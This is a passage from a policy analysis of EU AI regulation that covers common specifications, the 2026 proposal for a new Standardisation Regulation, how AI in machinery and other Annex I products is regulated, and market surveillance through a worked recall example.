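Industry's argument is convincing for logging or cybersecurity, where expertise matters most. It is much weaker for discrimination, because setting the missing threshold is a political and legal judgment. BEUC is right about that, but its solution would work only if legislators made such decisions themselves, which they mostly did not do in the AI Act.

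### Common specifications as a fallback

The Commission does not have to wait for the standards bodies indefinitely. Article 41 of the AI Act lets it adopt common specifications, which bring the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. It must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- no standards body accepted the request
- the standard did not arrive on time
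- the standard does not comply with the request
- the standard does not deal adequately with fundamental rights

The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect to publish one within a reasonable period. The missed deadlines satisfy the first part of this test, but the second part is harder to meet as long as JTC 21 seems close to finishing. A provider that does not follow common specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal any overlapping specifications.

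The fallback gives the Commission some leverage over the standards bodies, which is one reason they and their allies dislike it. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, published a critical assessment of the instrument in October 2024, as it recounts in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) says in *Common Specifications* that it is unclear who holds the copyright if the Commission borrows from existing standards. The board also warned that extending common specifications to more laws before the EU reformed the standardisation system could cause fragmentation.

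In June 2026 negotiators nevertheless reached a deal on part of the Omnibus IV package, which gives the Commission similar powers to write specifications under other product laws. Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) covers cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, machinery, batteries and ecodesign. The deal lets the Commission write specifications without first requesting a standard only as a last resort, and limits the power to 48 months. Article 41 of the AI Act always requires a prior request. A company that makes an industrial robot with AI may therefore have to follow specifications that the Commission adopted under two sets of conditions.

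### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the one from 2012. At a hearing in March, Guillaume Roty of the Standards Policy unit had called the revision a core element of the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's economic plan, according to the EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026).

The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). According to Bonini's *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento* (2026), they would also save companies 300 million euros a year. The Commission's 2023 request for AI standards allowed less than two years. If six years is normal and four would be a success, JTC 21's original deadline was never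 realistic, and the Commission deserves some of the blame for the delay.

The proposal would set clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission orders and define common specifications as a targeted fallback. Interim documents could support conformity while a full standard is being prepared. If this had been possible in 2025, JTC 21 might have given companies provisional documents to work with. Small-firm groups support the idea. Davide Galli, president of the association SMEunited, says in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that citing technical specifications, which are quicker to produce than full standards, could give small firms the presumption of conformity sooner.

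The Commission could also make more use of specifications written outside the European system, under certain conditions, and bring in other standards organisations when a need is urgent or highly specialised. *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), from the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, describes this as perhaps the most important change, because many of the main software standards come from bodies without formal EU recognition. The change would probably help with AI too. However, it would give the Commission more choice over who writes the rules, and a specialised body may be even less representative than JTC 21.

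To comply with the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling, the proposal would create repositories where anyone could read harmonised standards free of charge. Standards organisations would have to publish the names of everyone who helps draft a standard, so outsiders could see how many people in an AI working group came from large technology companies. The Commission also plans a Centre of Excellence to coordinate its own work on standards. This is a step towards the permanent body ANEC wants, but ΕΕΛΛΑΚ notes that the details of appointments and operations are still vague.

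Small firms have mixed feelings about the package. SMEunited, Small Business Standards (SBS) and the European Builders Confederation fear that free access will use up money that now helps their experts attend committees. They also object that the proposal seems to limit their representatives' role to standards that support EU laws, though small firms also need a voice in commercial standards. On 3 December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) repeated their call for stronger representation.

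The proposal is now before Parliament and the Council, which will have to settle, among other things, why its procedure for common specifications differs from the one in Omnibus IV. In April, the EU institutions signed a joint roadmap to conclude talks on the European Product Act, the wider package, by the last quarter of 2027, according to *Review of the market surveillance regulation*. The Annex III rules begin in the same quarter, so the first AI standards will almost certainly have to be finished under the 2012 procedure.

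## How AI in machines and other products is regulated and checked after sale

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections, and a law's section determines how much of the Act applies to AI inside the product. Section A contains laws that follow the New Legislative Framework (NLF), such as those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Section B contains laws on cars, tractors, trains, ships' equipment and aircraft, which mostly have their own approval systems. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the law on machinery from Section A to Section B. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in a copy of the Act.

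### What each list does

Products under Section A must comply with both their own product law and the AI Act. A lift maker, for example, must meet the requirements of the lift law and Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, but goes through only the assessment in the lift law. If that assessment involves a notified body, the body also examines the AI. Notified bodies for lifts or toys can do this under their existing designation if the designation process checked them against certain requirements of the AI Act. They must still apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the rules for AI in products begin.

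Only a few parts of the AI Act apply directly to high-risk AI in products that fall under Section B: the definition of high risk, a rule that lets member states allow trials in real conditions, and the Act's closing articles, most of which amend the product laws. The Act's AI requirements apply to a product only when the Commission writes them into the detailed rules under that product's law. In aviation, for example, the Commission must take the requirements into account when it sets rules on AI safety components. It has a good deal of freedom in how it does this, and no deadline.

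AI in a listed product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the first condition. Under its recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that decides whether a lift's doors may close therefore counts, while a convenience feature, such as software that sends an idle lift to the busiest floor, counts only if its failure would endanger someone. A radio device that needs third-party assessment only because it might cause interference is also no longer high-risk.

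The exemption for designs already on the market covers products too. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a lift model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the AI requirements.

### An industrial robot before and after the change

Suppose a company makes a robot arm that packs boxes beside workers. A camera feeds a machine-learning model, which stops the arm when somebody comes too close. The main law for this robot is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027.

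The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for six categories of product, summarised in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Two concern machine learning: safety components that learn and are sold separately, and machines with a learning safety system built in. The robot is in the second category, so a notified body must examine the system that stops the arm, but need not examine the motors or the gripper. The manufacturer can have the design examined, its whole quality system audited, or each robot checked individually. It cannot avoid the notified body by following a harmonised standard.

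These two categories cover systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and a manufacturer might argue that a model trained in the laboratory and frozen before delivery does not evolve. Devices that detect people also appear on a second list, for which a manufacturer may assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Whether an outsider ever examines the robot's model could therefore depend on what "self-evolving" means. The term's meaning could also affect whether the model counts as high-risk.

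The Commission can also change the lists by delegated act. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs on the compulsory list if, for example, it lacks suitable standards or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. As standards for machine learning improve, manufacturers will have a better case for moving machine learning to the second list.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the robot's manufacturer would have had to meet that Act's requirements as well as those of the Machinery Regulation. The Act would have required it to have a quality management system, keep logs, monitor the robot after sale and report serious incidents. The factory that bought the robot would also have had duties as a deployer, including telling its workers about the system before using it.

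Since the change, the manufacturer has dealt only with the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus, as published in the Official Journal, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts adding health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of that regulation. This instruction is much firmer than the one for aviation. The requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act's, and the delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the rules for AI in Section A products begin.

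The Commission has less time than the date suggests. It must consult national experts first, and Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, which either can extend by another two. Manufacturers also need time to redesign their machines and book a notified body, so requirements adopted in early 2028 would meet the legal deadline but come rather late for robot designers.

In the meantime, from January 2027, the manufacturer must assess the hazards that could arise as the robot's behaviour evolves, as far as they are foreseeable when it goes on sale, and the notified body checks the learning system against the requirements already in Annex III. Once the Commission has cited the standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act, machinery makers can also rely on them for a presumption of conformity until machinery has its own AI standards.

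The factory's duties are harder to replace, because the Machinery Regulation covers how machines are designed and built, and the list of AI Act articles that the Commission must reflect does not include the one on deployers. Other EU workplace safety law still applies to the employer, but the duty to tell workers about a high-risk AI system no longer covers this robot.

### How machinery came to move, and who writes the new rules

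The Commission's original plan did not include the move. The title of its November proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), lists amendments only to the AI Act and the aviation regulation. The Machinery Regulation was added during negotiations between Parliament and the Council. The two institutions had expected to agree in late April 2026, but disagreement over Annex I delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

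The official reasons are that the two laws might overlap, that machinery is a special sector and that its rules needed simplifying. These reasons have some merit. A robot maker now has one law to follow, and engineers who have spent years working on emergency stops and guards are well placed to judge whether a camera is a good substitute for them.

The main argument against the move is that it splits up a law meant to treat AI alike in every sector. Makers of lifts or medical devices can now ask for the same treatment, and if several get it, the same kind of model could be subject to different requirements in different products. If the delegated act copies the AI Act closely, workers beside robots lose little physical protection, but manufacturers also gain less simplification than they may have hoped for.

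The Omnibus assigns the drafting to the Commission without naming a department. DG GROW is responsible for machinery law, so its Machinery and Equipment unit would be the natural choice to write the text, with DG CNECT advising on what the AI Act's requirements mean.

### Overlaps in the sectors that stayed in Section A

Legislators were more cautious with toys, lifts, medical devices and the other Section A products. The Commission can limit specific AI Act duties if the product law already gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. By 2 August 2027, a year before the duties begin, it must adopt delegated acts specifying the systems and duties affected. For instance, if medical device law already required the same risk management as the AI Act, the Commission could remove the duplicate duty under the AI Act.

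The arrangement for lifts is safer for the public than the one for machinery. The AI Act's duties apply to a lift in full unless the Commission removes some of them, so if the Commission is late, the manufacturer spends more time and money but protection is not weakened. For machinery, the Commission has to add AI requirements to a product law, and those requirements are missing until it does.

These acts will supplement the AI Act, so DG CNECT will probably lead on them. But it needs DG GROW to judge whether lift law gives equivalent protection, and DG SANTE to do the same for medical devices.

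The AI Act already lets manufacturers handle AI risks within the risk and quality management systems they keep under product law, and the Commission must publish guidelines on this by 1 August 2027. The Commission must also request standards that help manufacturers comply with both laws together. A product that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

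### From an accident to a recall

Suppose the packing robot is on sale in several countries, and in one factory the camera fails to recognise a worker in poor light and the arm breaks the worker's wrist. The national market surveillance authority might hear of the accident from the employer, a labour inspector or the manufacturer. It might also hear from another country, through the EU's Safety Gate alert system or the database that the authorities share.

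The authority's basic powers come from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the Market Surveillance Regulation. The authority can demand documents, inspect premises without warning, and buy a sample under a false identity and take it apart. If it has sufficient reason to believe that the robot presents a risk, it must evaluate the robot against all the relevant requirements of the Machinery Regulation. If the robot fails, the authority orders the manufacturer to correct it, and the manufacturer must do so everywhere in the EU that it has sold the robot. If the manufacturer does not act in time, the authority restricts or bans sales, or has the robot withdrawn or recalled.

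The authority then informs the Commission and the other member states, explaining whether the fault lies in the robot or in a standard that the manufacturer followed. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take suitable action too. If a country objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the measure is justified. A decision upholding the measure binds every member state; otherwise, the authority must withdraw it. If the fault lies in a standard, the Commission can start the procedure for restricting or withdrawing the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

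The procedure for stand-alone AI, such as CV-screening software, has the same steps but a stricter timetable, and the authority can act on a wider range of harm. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* describes the national steps, and the European Commission's *Article 81* describes the steps that follow an objection. Products in Section A generally use the procedure in their own law, as long as it offers equivalent protection.

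| | Packing robot | CV-screening software |
|---|---|---|
| Governing procedure | Machinery Regulation, Articles 43 and 44 | AI Act, Articles 79 and 81 |
| Risks that count | Health and safety, and in some cases animals, property and the environment | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Time to correct the fault | A reasonable period that fits the risk | No more than 15 working days |
| Time for objections | Three months | Three months, or 30 days for a prohibited use of AI |
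| Time for the Commission's decision | No fixed limit | Six months from the notification, or 60 days for a prohibited use |

Fifteen working days may be enough to fix a broken log or withdraw a product, but it is very little time to retrain and retest a model that ranks older applicants too low. The provider may have to take its software off the market while it fixes the model.

The AI Act also covers three less typical cases. Under Article 80, an authority can challenge a provider that has wrongly decided its system is not high-risk. Article 82 lets an authority act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Article 83 covers formal faults such as a missing CE marking, which are the easiest to prove because an inspector can find them without understanding the model. The Machinery Regulation has close equivalents of Articles 82 and 83.

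When authorities have doubts about an AI model, the AI Act gives them more access than ordinary product law does. *Article 74* of the Act requires a provider to give them full access to its documentation and its training and test data, remotely if appropriate. They can also obtain the source code, but only if they need it to judge compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. This part of the Act no longer applies to machinery, so an authority investigating the robot would have to rely on the Machinery Regulation and its general powers, unless the delegated act provides similar powers.

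### What DG GROW coordinates and what it cannot do

Only national authorities can inspect the factory, order a correction or ban sales of the robot, and each member state sets its own penalties. DG GROW cannot recall the robot, but it supports the Union Product Compliance Network, in which the authorities plan joint work, and specialised groups in which inspectors of one type of product compare cases. Because DG GROW is responsible for machinery, it would also be expected to prepare the Commission's decision if countries disagreed about the robot.

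The Commission can make that decision only after a national authority has acted. If every authority overlooks a dangerous robot, or none has the staff to examine it, the Commission has no measure to confirm or reject. For AI systems, it can propose joint investigations with national authorities when a serious risk affects two or more countries. The AI Office, not DG GROW, helps coordinate these investigations.

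The AI Office is also the only part of the Commission that can act directly against an AI system. It supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. AI in products covered by Annex I is an exception. If a chatbot maker put its model in a lift, the national authority for lifts would still supervise the lift.

Such an authority automatically becomes the AI Act authority for its products unless the member state chooses another. For police use of biometrics, and for AI in migration and the courts, member states must choose a data protection authority or one that meets similar conditions. Financial supervisors check AI that banks use in their financial services.

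Member states were meant to designate their AI authorities by August 2025, but progress was slow. In July 2026, legislators said that delays in setting up the national authorities and in producing standards had made compliance harder than expected. Lifts already have an inspectorate, although it may have no staff who understand machine learning. An applicant harmed by CV-screening software may have no authority to turn to if the member state has not designated one.

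### How much the enforcement figures show

There is little evidence yet on how authorities check high-risk AI, because the rules have not begun to apply. Figures for ordinary goods are only a rough guide. *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that authorities checked nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces in 2026, and that 42% lacked required information, such as the name and contact details of a responsible person in the EU.

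The marketplaces themselves did better. In a year, the share that had registered with Safety Gate and named a contact for authorities rose from 53% to 91%, and the share with a contact point for consumers rose from 64% to 100%. Companies evidently respond when authorities check a simple duty more than once.

These findings do not show whether the products were safe, because a cot can be safe or dangerous whether or not its listing is complete. The check also covered only two types of product, so the 42% figure cannot be applied to all goods sold online, let alone to AI.

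An inspector can see in minutes that a listing has no EU contact, but to find out whether a robot's camera misses people in poor light, someone has to obtain the robot, recreate the conditions and repeat the test many times. To check hiring software, the inspector needs data on applicants and a view of what counts as discrimination. Given how often sellers get the simple duties wrong, authorities probably will not find the difficult faults without more specialists.

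### The European Product Act and the case for an EU authority

The Commission wants to use the European Product Act to revise the NLF and the Market Surveillance Regulation, along with the rules on standardisation. In a reply published by the European Parliament (2026), it said it expected to propose the NLF and market surveillance revisions in the third quarter of the year. On 10 September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) still described the change to import controls as a plan. The change was aimed at illegal Chinese products, and the article also discussed the Chinese marketplaces Shein and Temu.

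Article 74 of the AI Act applies the Market Surveillance Regulation, which also covers cheap imported goods, to AI systems and treats every reference to a product in that regulation as including them. New powers for inspectors under the regulation could therefore extend to AI even if they were drafted without AI in mind. Changes to the NLF would not carry over in the same way, because it is mainly a template. The AI Act has its own copy of the relevant rules, which legislators would have to amend separately.

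In its *Position paper on the European Product Act market surveillance*, Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, asks for a new definition of a "product presenting a risk". Article 79 of the AI Act takes the existing definition from the Market Surveillance Regulation and extends it to fundamental rights. If legislators narrowed that definition for toys or tools, they could also make it harder for an authority to open a case about AI.

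Orgalim also wants an EU Market Surveillance Authority and minimum criteria for checks, so that authorities carry out more of them. The industry group wants more checks because its members pay for testing and paperwork and lose sales to competitors that skip both. BEUC's *Towards the EU Product Act* (2026) similarly argues that unsafe imports endanger buyers and are unfair to businesses that obey the rules. The consumer federation wants stronger surveillance and tighter conditions for putting products on the market.

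An EU authority could employ specialists small countries cannot afford, and test a product once instead of having several countries repeat the tests. It could also open a case when no national authority does, so the Commission would no longer depend on others to act first.

On the other hand, inspectors have to visit factories, ports and warehouses, and national authorities already have people there who know the local companies and courts. A new body would take years to recruit staff and might compete with national authorities for the same few experts. Governments could also treat it as a reason to spend less on their own inspectors. For AI, the EU would also have to decide how to divide the work between the new body and the AI Office.

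The case for a central authority is stronger for software than for machines. CV-screening software is the same in Lisbon and Helsinki, and a specialist can examine it from anywhere. An inspector has to see the packing robot in the factory, because the lighting or the camera's position may explain the accident. For machines, a shared laboratory and a pool of AI experts whom national inspectors could call on would probably achieve most of what Orgalim wants at lower cost.

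Parliament and the Council would have to approve any such change. Until they do, the 2019 rules apply, and authorities must prepare for the first high-risk AI cases with their current powers and staff.
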